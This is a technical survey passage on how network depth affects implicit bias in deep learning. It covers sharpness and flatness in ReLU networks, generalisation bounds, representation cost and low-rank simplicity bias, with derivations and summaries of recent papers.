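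The paper tests this in two ways. The first test uses a 3-by-3 matrix with six known entries, which has infinitely many rank-two completions but none of rank one. Most of 500 simulations of infinitely deep networks ended near the same rank-two completion. The volume around a point in that cluster was larger than around any of 24 randomly chosen rank-two completions, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. In the second test, 20-layer networks started at rank one and had to complete a 2-by-2 matrix from its diagonal. Gradient flow kept them at rank one, and the 1,072 outcomes clustered near the completions with the highest volume.

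Both results could have a simpler explanation, a preference for small matrices. In the second test, volume falls as the one nonzero singular value grows, so the completions with the highest volume also have the smallest norm. In the first, the missing entries of the random completions were drawn with a standard deviation of 10, while those at the chosen point in the cluster were all below 2 in absolute value. A stronger test would use a problem in which volume and norm favour different completions. Even if the volume account is right, a preference for high volume lowers test error only when the true matrix lies in a high-volume region.

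### Where depth helps, hurts or makes no difference

| Setting | Effect of more layers on test error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined regression, at a global minimum | None | The data fix the function |
| Underdetermined regression, first layer starting at zero | None | Gradient flow learns the minimum-norm fit |
| The same regression with larger starting weights | Unclear; an upper bound eventually rises | Later layers act on a leftover part of the random start |
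| Bayesian average, one output | None | The prior treats all directions alike |
| One network from the Bayesian posterior | Lower for weak signals, higher for strong ones | Depth matches the random part to the signal |
| Gradient descent on a low-rank matrix with few observations | Lower, mostly because of the third layer | Large singular values outgrow small ones |
| Solution with the lowest Hessian trace, same task with suitable random measurements | Little change beyond two layers | The penalty stays close to the nuclear norm |
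| Guess and check, rank-one matrix, fixed width | Lower | Long random products are nearly rank one |
| Guess and check, width far greater than depth | Almost none; error stays at chance | Entries are nearly independent |
| High-rank matrix with few observations | Can be higher | The preference for low rank is wrong for the task |
| Peleg and Hein's experiments | Higher for both guess and check and gradient descent | Unknown, possibly confounding factors |

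## Are deeper ReLU networks sharper, and does that affect generalisation?

Deeper nonlinear networks often end up sharper, but depth can also make them flatter, depending on the data and the activation function. Most theoretical results on whether sharpness affects generalisation are for networks with one hidden layer. If the input is a single number and the loss is squared error, flat solutions of these networks must be fairly smooth functions. When the input has many variables, flat solutions can still fit noise and generalise badly.

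### Measurements at different depths

Cohen and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments in 2021. According to Yoo and colleagues' summary, Cohen's team followed gradient flow and recorded the highest sharpness along the path, because under gradient descent with step size η the sharpness stops rising near 2/η. This peak rose with depth in fully connected networks of fixed width. Yoo and colleagues found the same trend in tanh networks of width 512 with three, four and five layers, trained with squared error on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

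The trend can reverse on smaller datasets. Yoo and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of classes with four activation functions: none (a linear network), tanh, ELU and SiLU. ELU leaves positive inputs unchanged and levels off at −1 for negative ones, while SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that halves inputs close to zero. The table shows the change in average final sharpness from three layers to five at width 1,024. Q is their measure of a dataset's difficulty.

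| Data | Average Q | Linear | tanh | ELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs (cats, dogs) | 0.22 | −8% | −9% | −16% | −39% |
| 100 spoken words (yes, no) | 0.26 | −5% | −9% | −13% | −28% |
| 100 house numbers (3, 5) | 1.16 | +20% | +15% | +5% | −14% |
| 300 photographs (cats, dogs) | 1.70 | +26% | +21% | +13% | −20% |

For the first three kinds of network, depth lowers the sharpness when Q is below 1 and raises it when Q is above 1, as the theory for one neuron per layer predicts at these depths. SiLU networks become flatter with depth in every row, and a rough calculation suggests why. If each activation function multiplies its input by c, the main term in the predicted sharpness changes from ΛQ^(1−1/L) to Λ(c²Q)^(1−1/L), where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of x x^T. With c = ½, depth raises this term only if Q is above 4. The formula then predicts changes of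 −32, −31, −15 and −11 per cent for SiLU, close to the measured ones. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the same formula with c = 1 is off by 10 to 19 percentage points for linear networks.

These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of depth. The standard random starting weights shrink a signal by a factor of about √3 in each linear layer, so the deeper networks also started with smaller outputs. Yoo and colleagues did not include ReLU in this experiment.

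Mulayoff and Michaeli trained fully connected ReLU networks, with 784 neurons in every layer, to remove heavy noise from images of handwritten digits. They varied the depth L and the step size η, started every layer at the identity, and measured the sharpness where stochastic gradient descent settled. The lowest sharpness they found at each depth grew roughly in proportion to L, and the largest usable step size shrank like 1/L. The two findings are linked, because training can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η. Both agree with the formula for linear networks when the target's largest singular value is near 1. With random starting weights, the networks ended at sharper minima and could not use such large steps.

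Mulayoff and Michaeli looked for the flattest minimum that training could reach at each depth, while Yoo and colleagues measured the sharpness where gradient flow ends from one kind of initialisation. The sharpness where gradient flow ends can fall with depth even while the sharpness of the flattest reachable minimum rises.

*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* reports that, among residual networks without the 1/√L factor on their branches, deeper ones were also sharper early in training.

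### What carries over from linear networks

The rescaling symmetry survives in ReLU networks, and it gives a lower bound on sharpness at any depth. Take a ReLU network without bias terms that fits every label exactly. Multiplying layer k by 1 + t_k, with t_k small, multiplies every output by about 1 + t_k. If all the layers change in this way, the loss rises by about (t_1 + ... + t_L)² Y, where Y is the mean squared label, while the weights move a squared distance of Σ t_k² ‖W_k‖². Choosing each t_k in proportion to 1/‖W_k‖² gives the steepest of these directions, so

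sharpness ≥ 2Y (1/‖W_1‖² + ... + 1/‖W_L‖²),

where ‖W_k‖ is the Frobenius norm. With one weight per layer and no nonlinearity, this is the exact formula for the sharpness. If every layer has the same norm, and that norm does not change with depth, the bound grows in proportion to L. It is weak for wide networks, whose layers have large norms, and it gives no positive floor because all the norms can grow together.

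Layer balance survives for each hidden neuron of a ReLU network, but other activation functions have different conserved quantities. Consider a network v tanh(u) with a single input of 1. Each weight moves in proportion to the output's derivative with respect to it, tanh(u) for v and v/cosh²(u) for u, so

v² − sinh²(u)

stays constant. From a tiny start and with a target of 1, the weights end at about v = 1.27 and u = 1.06, instead of both at 1. Yoo and colleagues derive such a law for two-layer networks with one hidden neuron, perpendicular inputs and an activation function whose slope is never zero.

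Mulayoff and Michaeli also checked whether flat ReLU networks amplify signals evenly, as flat linear ones do. They trained a six-layer network from four random starts with each of two methods: stochastic gradient descent with large steps, and Adam (a method that adapts the step size for each weight) with small ones. Stochastic gradient descent reached minima about six times as flat as Adam's. They estimated the largest gain up to each layer by searching for the input that the network amplified most. This gain stayed moderate in the flatter networks but was often large in the sharper ones. However, in all 16 pairings of a flat minimum with a sharp one, the flat minimum looked sharper along the straight line between them.

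Several results for linear networks fail for ReLU networks. A ReLU network has no single end-to-end matrix, so the formula that gives the lowest sharpness from that matrix's singular values no longer applies. Adding layers also changes which functions the network can compute. Having more examples than input dimensions no longer determines the function, because a ReLU network can change slope between examples. Flatness could therefore affect generalisation in problems where it could not for a linear network.

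### One input: flat solutions are smooth

For a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ v_k ReLU(w_k · x − b_k) + β,

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that low sharpness limits a weighted sum of the neurons' sizes.

The main step is short. At an interpolating solution, the sharpness is at least twice the squared length of the average gradient of the output. Let P_k be the share of training examples on which neuron k is active, meaning that its ReLU has a positive input. The average derivative with respect to v_k is P_k times the neuron's mean activation on those examples. The average derivatives with respect to w_k and b_k have a combined length of |v_k| P_k √(1 + |m_k|²), where m_k is the mean of the inputs that activate the neuron. The squares of two numbers add up to at least twice their product,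 and the output bias β adds 1, so

Σ |v_k| |w_k| g_k ≤ sharpness/4 − 1/2.

The weight g_k is the product of P_k², the mean distance of the active examples from the neuron's boundary, and √(1 + |m_k|²). Liang and colleagues compute g_k for each side of the boundary and use the smaller value. If the network doesn't fit the data exactly, they add (R + 1)√loss to the right side, where R is the largest input length.

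With a one-dimensional input, each neuron puts a kink in the graph of f, and the slope changes by |v_k| |w_k| there, so flatness limits the total change in slope. If the inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], g is about 0.14 for a kink at 0 but 0.00017 for a kink at 0.9, because few examples lie beyond 0.9. For an interpolating solution with a sharpness of at most 20, the slope can therefore change by at most 32 at 0 but by up to about 26,000 at 0.9.

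According to Liang and colleagues, Mulayoff and colleagues linked stability to smoothness for interpolating solutions in 2021, and Qiao and colleagues extended the link to noisy data in 2024. With n noisy examples, stable solutions have a squared error of order n^(−4/5) on any interval strictly inside the data, which is nearly the best possible rate. Flatness constrains the function much less near the ends of the data. Over the whole interval, Liang and colleagues prove a slower rate of n^(−4/11) and show that no method can achieve a faster rate than n^(−1/2) for the class of functions that flatness allows.

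### Many inputs: neural shattering

If the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, more of them lie near the edge as d grows. The weight g for a neuron whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre shrinks like (1 − t)^(d+2). In ten dimensions, moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.75 divides this expression by 4,096. The number of separate caps that such boundaries can cut off the ball also grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore use many neurons, each with large weights but active on only a few examples, and still be flat. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

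Over all stable solutions trained on n examples in d dimensions, the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test loss) shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving n^(−2/(d+1)) takes about 45 times as many examples in ten dimensions and more than 10^15 times as many in 100. For solutions with small weights, such as those that weight decay favours, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

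Trained networks show the same problem. Liang and colleagues trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With large steps, the sharpness hovered around 2/η and the neurons were active on at most a tenth of the examples, but their weights stayed large. The paper reports an error of 1.105, about the variance of the noise. With weight decay and a step size 90 times smaller, the error was 0.055. These figures make sense only as errors against the noiseless function, since fitting the noise gives a low error on the noisy labels. The first run shows that large steps are not enough to prevent overfitting. But the two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so comparing them does not show that flatness causes overfitting.

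### The shape of the data

Networks generalise well on real images, even though each image has thousands of inputs. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this by how easily ReLU neurons can cut the data into small pieces. Its main tool is a point's half-space depth, the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any hyperplane through that point. If a neuron's boundary passes through a point of depth T, at least a share T of the examples lies on each side, so flatness limits the neuron's size. The paper uses this limit in the region where depth is at least T and bounds the remaining error by the share of the data outside that region.

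If the data lie on several m-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent depends on m rather than the input dimension, so data with a simple structure can avoid the worst of the slowdown that high-dimensional inputs cause.

Data on the surface of a sphere are the opposite extreme, because a hyperplane can cut off any single example. The paper proves that stable networks can then fit any labels exactly. To see how little curvature this takes, give each example its own neuron, active on that example alone, and let the labels be 1 or −1. If A is the neuron's activation on its example and v its output weight, the squared gradient of the output on that example is A² + 2v², plus 1 for the output bias. Since A|v| = 1, the first part can be as low as 2√2. The neurons share no examples, so the sharpness is

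2 + 4√2/n.

The output bias alone contributes 2 to the sharpness, so no network of this form can have a sharpness below 2. Memorising a thousand random labels therefore raises the sharpness less than 0.3 per cent above this minimum.

### Logistic loss allows flat overfitting even in one dimension

The smoothness result depends on squared error. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take n equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 with arbitrary labels of 1 and −1. They construct a network with one hidden layer whose output is γ times the correct label at every example, with a sharpness of at most order

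(n²γ + 1) e^(−γ).

For n = 100 and γ = 20, this expression is about 0.0004. Raising γ makes the network arbitrarily flat, even if the labels are pure noise. But with squared error, a network that fits noisy labels at many points on a line must be sharp.

The difference comes from the loss rather than the function. The logistic loss has curvature p(1 − p) with respect to the output, where p is the predicted probability of one class. This curvature goes to zero as the network becomes certain. Qiao and Wang therefore prove a positive result only for inputs between the leftmost and rightmost regions where the predictions remain uncertain. Flat solutions achieve nearly optimal error there, provided their overall error already shrinks as the dataset grows. The paper does not prove whether gradient descent reaches the good solutions or the bad ones.

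### Does rescaling make flatness meaningless?

Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection shows that sharp solutions can generalise. Qiao and Wang point out that it does not show that flat solutions can fail to generalise, because rescaling cannot make every network arbitrarily flat.

One reply is to consider only the flattest solutions, which rescaling cannot make flatter. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) does this for networks with one hidden layer, measuring flatness by the Hessian trace. The inputs are Gaussian, there are as many examples as input dimensions, and the labels depend on only a few directions of the input. For ReLU, bad solutions whose hidden weights are nearly perpendicular to those directions have a trace at least of order √n times a lower bound on the trace, however they are rescaled. The paper then proves that a solution whose trace is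 within a constant factor of this bound generalises, provided that the labels come from a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, the network can represent them almost exactly, and there is almost no noise. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 hidden neurons, the result requires the noise to have a standard deviation below about 0.0007, up to constants.

The guarantees hold with high probability for a single network. Vardhan and colleagues say that extending them to all the flattest networks at once would require knowing how large that set is. This gap matters, because training chooses the hidden weights after seeing the data. On an example with input x_i, a ReLU neuron without a bias adds A² + v²|x_i|² to the squared gradient, which is at least 2A|v||x_i|. At any interpolating solution, therefore,

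Hessian trace ≥ (4/n) Σ |x_i| |y_i|.

If the inputs are linearly independent, each example can again have its own neuron, and balancing A against |v||x_i| attains this bound. Such a network memorises the data, but it has the minimum trace among interpolating solutions.

Suppose the labels are a single ReLU of one Gaussian direction. In high dimensions, the network that uses the true direction has a trace about 25 per cent higher than the memorising one. On new inputs, about half of the memorising network's neurons are active at once, so its average prediction grows at least like √n, while the correct average stays at 0.4. The flattest ReLU networks therefore do not always generalise. This is consistent with the theorems, because the hidden weights in this example depend on the sample.

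The experiments by Vardhan and colleagues also gave mixed results for ReLU networks. They used 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden neurons, fixed the hidden weights at different angles to the true directions, and solved for the flattest output weights. Low trace was associated with low test error when the labels depended on five directions, but not when they were a ReLU of a single direction. The association was also absent for a target that networks with two hidden layers learn more easily than networks with one. All the theorems concern networks with a single hidden layer, so they do not show the effect of adding depth.

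### Results for more than one hidden layer

A different argument works at any depth, because it uses only the first layer. Write the network as f(x) = F(W_1 x), where F contains all the later layers, and let δ be the gradient of the output with respect to W_1 x. The gradient with respect to W_1 has size |δ||x|, and the gradient with respect to the input has size at most σ_1|δ|, where σ_1 is the largest singular value of W_1. At an interpolating solution,

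average of |gradient with respect to x|² ≤ (σ_1² / (2ρ²)) × Hessian trace,

where ρ is the length of the shortest training input. A flat network with a moderate first layer is therefore not very sensitive to small changes in its training inputs.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) adapts this argument to remove the effect of rescaling. It treats all weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point and measures the Hessian trace on the resulting space. An interpolating solution is stable here if one step of linearised stochastic gradient descent with batch size B does not increase the expected squared distance from it. At a stable solution, the adjusted trace is at most 2B/η, and this trace in turn limits the network's sensitivity to its inputs.

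The theorem allows many layers after the first, but it assumes a constant relating the adjusted gradient to the first layer's gradient and does not specify how that constant depends on depth. The numerical test used a two-layer ReLU network with ten hidden neurons and 25 examples. All 11 stable combinations of step size and batch size satisfied the bound on the adjusted trace.

Even without the adjustment, the bound on sensitivity becomes looser with depth. In an L-layer network with one weight per layer and inputs of 1 and −1, the right side of the bound is L times the left at the flattest minimum, because the trace sums contributions from all layers and the proof uses only one. The bound therefore cannot show whether depth makes the learned function smoother.

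Low sensitivity at the training examples is also weak evidence of how the network behaves on distant inputs. To obtain a generalisation bound, Miyagawa assumes that new inputs are likely to lie near training ones. Placing an example within 0.5 of every point in a ball of radius 1 takes at least 1,024 examples in ten dimensions and at least 2^100 in 100 dimensions. Removing the rescaling symmetry does not avoid this problem. It does not prevent neural shattering either, because the bound by Liang, Qiao and colleagues already depends only on the product |v_k||w_k|, which rescaling does not change.

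### Regularised networks can be sharper and better

Experiments on practical networks also provide evidence against flatness as a general predictor of generalisation. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG19) and a vision transformer on standard image datasets. They compared unregularised training with weight decay, data augmentation (random rotations and crops), sharpness-aware minimisation and combinations of these. Each comparison used ten pairs of runs with the same starting weights and data order.

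Two of the three sharpness measures are unaffected by rescaling. The regularised networks were often sharper, yet they often had higher test accuracy, more reliable confidence estimates and greater robustness to corrupted images. Sharpness-aware minimisation often led to sharper solutions, even though it aims for flat ones. Among unregularised networks, however, flatter solutions tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. This link disappeared in networks trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation.

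Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function. In a smaller experiment, they trained three-layer networks to separate two rings of points. Moving the rings closer together made the solutions sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. Random labels also made the solutions sharper, but generally lowered test accuracy. High sharpness can therefore occur when a network has learned a difficult but correct boundary or when it has memorised noise.

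Part of the result for image networks may come from the cross-entropy loss, which, like the logistic loss, flattens as a network becomes more certain of its training labels. Sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling between layers do not remove this effect, because larger outputs change the function the network computes. Regularisation usually keeps a network less certain, and the runs in each comparison were trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the data), not to the same training loss. An unregularised network could therefore look flatter simply because it had fitted its training labels more confidently.

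## Do deeper ReLU networks learn simpler functions?

Deeper ReLU networks tend to find solutions of lower rank, meaning that they pass signals through fewer independent directions. They have this tendency even with random weights, and training and weight decay can each strengthen it. The clearest proofs apply to networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, but gradient descent may not find these networks. Low rank is also only one kind of simplicity. In several experiments, test error first fell and then rose as layers were added.

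### The smallest weights that compute a function

Many weight settings compute the same function f. The representation cost R(f) is the smallest sum of squared weights among them. It matters under weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Whatever function the network ends up computing, the penalty is lowest if it uses the smallest weights for that function. Minimising the penalised loss over weights is therefore the same as minimising

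loss(f) + λR(f)

over functions. Cross-entropy has a similar effect without a penalty, because it favours a small sum of squared weights at a given margin. With squared error and no weight decay, there is no such general link, as the diagonal networks showed.

For a deep linear network with end-to-end matrix M, the representation cost is

R = L (σ_1^(2/L) + σ_2^(2/L) + ...),

where the σ_i are the singular values of M. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, state this for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. A balanced network has this cost, because each of its L layers has singular values σ_i^(1/L).

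No other weights cost less. Write s_i(W) for the i-th largest singular value of a matrix W. An inequality due to Horn holds for any positive power p:

Σ_i s_i(W_L ... W_1)^p ≤ Σ_i s_i(W_L)^p ... s_i(W_1)^p.

With p = 2/L, each term on the right is the geometric mean of the L numbers s_i(W_k)², so it is at most their average. Summing over i shows that Σ σ_i^(2/L) is at most 1/L times the sum of all squared weights, as claimed.

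As the number of layers L grows, R/L approaches the rank of M, but a small singular value contributes close to 1 only when there are many layers. A singular value of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to R/L with two layers, 0.40 with ten and 0.91 with a hundred.

### A rank for nonlinear functions

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extends this limit to ReLU networks. Their functions are piecewise linear, and there are two natural ways to define the rank of such a function:

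- The Jacobian rank is the highest rank of the function's matrix of slopes in any of its linear regions.
- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be split into two piecewise linear steps, f(x) = h(g(x)), where g outputs only k numbers.

Jacot proves that, on any bounded set of inputs,

Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank.

The lower bound follows from the linear case. Within one linear region, each ReLU either passes on its input or sets it to zero, so the matrix of slopes is a product of the weight matrices with some rows set to zero. This cannot increase the sum of squared weights, so the singular values s_i of the matrix of slopes satisfy Σ s_i^(2/L) ≤ R(f)/L.

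The upper bound comes from constructing a network in which a fixed number of layers compute g, another fixed number compute h, and all the layers in between copy k numbers unchanged. Each copying layer needs k weights of 1, which adds k to the cost. The cost of computing g and h does not grow with L, so the average cost per layer approaches k as L increases.

The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank are usually, but not always, equal. Jacot gives a function on the plane whose outputs all lie on the two diagonals. In each linear region the output depends on a single number, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The bottleneck rank is 2 because the function leaves points on the diagonals where they are, and no continuous function can encode an X shape in one number from which another continuous function can recover it. Jacot conjectures that the limit of R(f)/L always equals the bottleneck rank.

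A function with low bottleneck rank can still be complicated. For example, a curve that winds through a thousand labels has rank one, because a single number can locate any point on it.

### Too many layers can lead to rank one

Such a curve is a problem for very deep networks with weight decay. A network can fit any finite training set with a function of rank one, by projecting the inputs onto a line where no two of them coincide and then following a path through the labels. This costs L + C_N, where C_N depends on the N training examples but not on depth. The global minimum of the penalised loss cannot cost more, so

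R(f)/L ≤ 1 + C_N/L.

Once the depth L exceeds C_N, the second singular value of the slopes is at most ((1 + C_N/L)/2)^(L/2), which shrinks exponentially with depth. The best solution is then close to rank one even if the true function has a higher rank. Linear networks largely avoid this problem because a rank-one matrix can't fit arbitrary data.

With more data, a rank-one function needs a longer winding path to fit every point. If the true function has rank k, its outputs fill a k-dimensional region, and the shortest path through N random points in that region has a length of order N^(1−1/k). Because the inputs lie in a bounded region, a rank-one fit must have a slope of at least that order somewhere, so its R/L is at least of order N^((2/L)(1−1/k)). The true function's R/L is at most k + C/L, where C does not depend on N. There is therefore a range of depths in which the true function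 has a lower R/L than any rank-one fit, and Jacot expects networks to recover the true rank roughly in that range. With fewer layers, they may overestimate it.

The range grows slowly with the sample. If we ignore the constants, the true function is cheaper when

L < 2(1 − 1/k) ln N / ln k.

For k = 2, this is about ten layers for a thousand examples and twenty for a million. The real range may be wider, because the argument gives only a lower bound on the cost of rank-one fits.

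In practice, gradient descent seems to avoid the problem. Jacot trained a 13-layer network with weight decay on 500 examples of a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. Its middle layers had a rank of about 4 and almost copied their inputs, as in the construction. Jacot never saw gradient descent underestimate the true rank, even in very deep networks, and suggests that it stops at one of the many local minima. Another possible reason is that steep functions lie at sharp minima, where gradient descent cannot settle, although theorists have shown this only for shallow networks with one input.

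Local minima also exist in deep linear networks with weight decay. *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2024) shows that with three or more layers these minima can have different ranks, so gradient descent may stop at one whose rank is too high. Stochastic gradient descent is random enough that it can jump from there to a lower-rank minimum, but it can't jump back.

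Low rank also changes the shape of a classifier's decision boundaries. In a rank-one classifier, the classes lie along a single dimension, so no three can meet at a point. On a problem with four classes in the plane, Jacot found that two-layer networks had such meeting points but nine-layer networks did not. Weight decay made little difference, as expected with cross-entropy.

### How a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle

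Small starting weights can also produce low rank, even without weight decay. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the start of training, when all the weights are close to zero, near the saddle at the origin.

When the weights are near zero, the loss changes by approximately the sum of the outputs, each multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output at zero. In a network with L layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^L. As a result, the direction of the weights can settle while they are still tiny, and they then grow rapidly in that direction.

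The fastest of these escape directions lowers the loss most for a given sum of squared weights, so it favours functions that can be represented with small weights. Suppose the squared weights of an L-layer network add up to L, an average of 1 per layer. If a layer with a sum of 1 has several nonzero singular values, each of them is below 1, so the layer shrinks every signal. This shrinkage multiplies over the layers, so the fastest direction can have only a few such layers.

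To measure this, let s be the amount by which the fastest direction lowers the loss at this weight size, and let r = ‖X‖‖G‖/s. Then for any fraction p, at least (1 − p)L layers have activations with at most a share

2 ln(r) / (pL)

of their squared size outside their main direction. Bantzis and colleagues then show that once one layer's activations are close enough to rank one, all later layers are nearly rank one too. For layer ℓ, the share of the squared weights outside the largest singular value is at most

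8c / (√ℓ − c), where c = r √(2 ln r) and ℓ > c².

This bound tightens with the layer's position ℓ, not directly with the total depth L. Adding layers never reduces s, so c does not grow. A deeper network therefore has more layers for which the bound is strong, but its first layers remain unconstrained.

The constants are so large that the bound falls below 100 per cent, and so becomes informative, only after layer 81c². For eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with slopes that alternate between 1 and −1, this threshold is above a thousand layers whatever the network's depth. The first inequality is more useful. In a 100-layer network on the same data, it guarantees that at least half the layers have no more than about 11 per cent of their activations' squared size outside the main direction.

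On the same eight points, the first layers can have a higher rank. With three layers, the best escape direction in which every matrix has rank one reaches s = 0.41, but a direction whose first matrix has rank two reaches s = 0.5. Gradient descent found the faster direction more often as the network got wider. In a deep linear network, by contrast, every layer has rank one during the first escape.

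Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits from small weights. After the first drop in loss, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six. A second emerged towards the end of training. The plateaus between drops were more distinct with six layers than with four. The researchers conjecture that ReLU networks move through saddles of increasing bottleneck rank until they can fit the data, much as linear networks move through matrices of increasing rank.

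### When gradient flow does not minimise rank or norm

Rank is not always low in shallow ReLU networks. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2023) study a two-layer network with two hidden neurons, two inputs of length 1 at an angle between 90 and 180 degrees, and two independent targets of length 1. A first layer of rank one can fit these data if its two neurons point in opposite directions, each active on a different input. They prove that gradient flow from small weights never ends at such a solution and that, with at least a constant probability, it ends at an exact fit that is not close to rank one.

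This is because a neuron active on only one input moves only along that input. If each neuron starts active on a different input, the two end up pointing roughly along the two inputs, which are not opposite, so the first layer has rank two. This solution also has smaller weights. When the inputs are 120 degrees apart, the smallest sum of squared weights is 4 with one neuron along each input and about 4.6 for the best fit whose first layer has rank one. A small weight norm therefore does not imply low rank in a two-layer network.

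With many layers it does. Timor and colleagues assume that a smaller network with k layers, each of Frobenius norm at most B, fits non-negative labels, and that some input of length at most 1 has a label of at least 1. In the L-layer network with the smallest weights that fit the data, the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm is then on average at least

B^(−k/L).

A ratio of 1 means rank one. For k = 3 and B = 3, the bound is 0.72 with ten layers, 0.90 with thirty and 0.97 with a hundred. In the proof, the largest singular values average at least 1 because the output must be at least as large as the input for one example. The Frobenius norms need not be much larger than 1 because the extra layers only have to copy a single non-negative number.

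For binary classification, the corresponding limit is 1/√2, the ratio for a matrix with two equal singular values. This makes sense because the output can now be negative, and without bias terms a ReLU network needs one neuron to carry positive values and another to carry negative ones. Both theorems describe an average over layers, so a few layers may have high rank, and both concern global optima, which gradient flow may not reach.

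Whether gradient flow on squared error finds small weights depends on the data. Vardi and Shamir (2021) studied a single ReLU neuron. They proved that there is no single nontrivial function of the weights that gradient flow minimises, among weights that fit the data, for every dataset and starting point. A neuron stops learning from an example once its output on that example is zero, so the final weights depend on when this happens for each example. As Timor and colleagues point out, the proof does not rule out a bias towards low rank. A single neuron has no rank to reduce, and a method can favour low rank on most datasets but not all.

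On typical data with very many inputs, gradient descent does come close to the smallest weights. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study one hidden layer of one or two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights. If n random examples have d white inputs and d is much larger than n², the distance between the solution that gradient descent finds and the one with the smallest norm is of order

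√(n/d).

With 100 examples and a million inputs, this is about 0.01. The distance is small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the examples hardly affect each other. Lai and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so the distance is not zero. Nobody has proved similar results for deep networks. If they held, the representation cost would be much more useful for understanding training without weight decay.

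### Rank before and after training

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, measured how rank depends on depth at initialisation and after training. They computed the effective rank of a table of similarities between the network's features for different inputs, where the features are the inputs to its last layer. (They report the logarithm of the effective rank as defined earlier.)

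They first drew 4,096 random networks of width 32 at each of several depths from one to 16. The effective rank fell with depth in both linear and ReLU networks. For linear networks, this is the familiar effect of multiplying many random matrices. The networks were untrained, so the drop in rank comes only from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

To find out whether training adds anything, they trained linear networks of up to 32 layers from two kinds of initialisation. In one, every network had ordinary random weights. In the other, the shallower networks started with the same low-rank distribution as the 32-layer one. The shallower networks still ended at higher effective ranks, so the starting rank does not fully explain the effect of depth. However, the deepest networks did not fit the training data completely, despite an extensive search over training settings, so their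 low final rank may partly reflect incomplete training.

A related experiment trained ReLU networks of up to about 60 layers on linear functions of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted all of them, but deep networks had a training error that grew with depth and with the rank of the target. Huh and colleagues see this as a sign of the low-rank bias, but the same doubt applies here, because deep networks without residual connections are also hard to train.

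Depth mattered more than the choice of optimiser. Deeper linear networks reached lower effective ranks with each of five optimisers, including one that uses no gradients. A similar trend appeared in nonlinear networks with each of six activation functions.

Smoothness of the activation function may matter too. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, trained four-layer networks on synthetic data with 32 inputs and four classes. Most singular values of the weight matrices barely changed during training with smooth activation functions, but changed noticeably more with ReLU and two of its variants. This result concerns the rank of the change in the weights, which can be low even if the weights themselves have full rank. The paper's theory covers only two-layer networks with smooth activations and a fixed last layer, so it does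 not predict an effect of depth.

### Practical networks and weight decay

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the singular values of weight matrices in a convolutional image classifier, an image generator, a recurrent speech recogniser and a transformer trained on text. Large singular values grew disproportionately, as in deep linear networks, and the effective rank of nearly all the matrices fell during training. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last layer's left performance close to that of the full network.

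The explanation from linear theory carries over less well. It assumes balanced layers, whose singular vectors are aligned from the start. Yunis found no alignment at the start and only weak, temporary alignment during training. So although the pattern of growth resembles the linear prediction, its cause in these networks must be at least partly different. The experiments compared layers within each network instead of networks of different depths, so they don't show whether more layers strengthen the effect.

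Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank in all four kinds of network, until it was so strong that all the weights collapsed towards zero. Moderate weight decay could improve performance over none, but performance suffered when the rank became too low.

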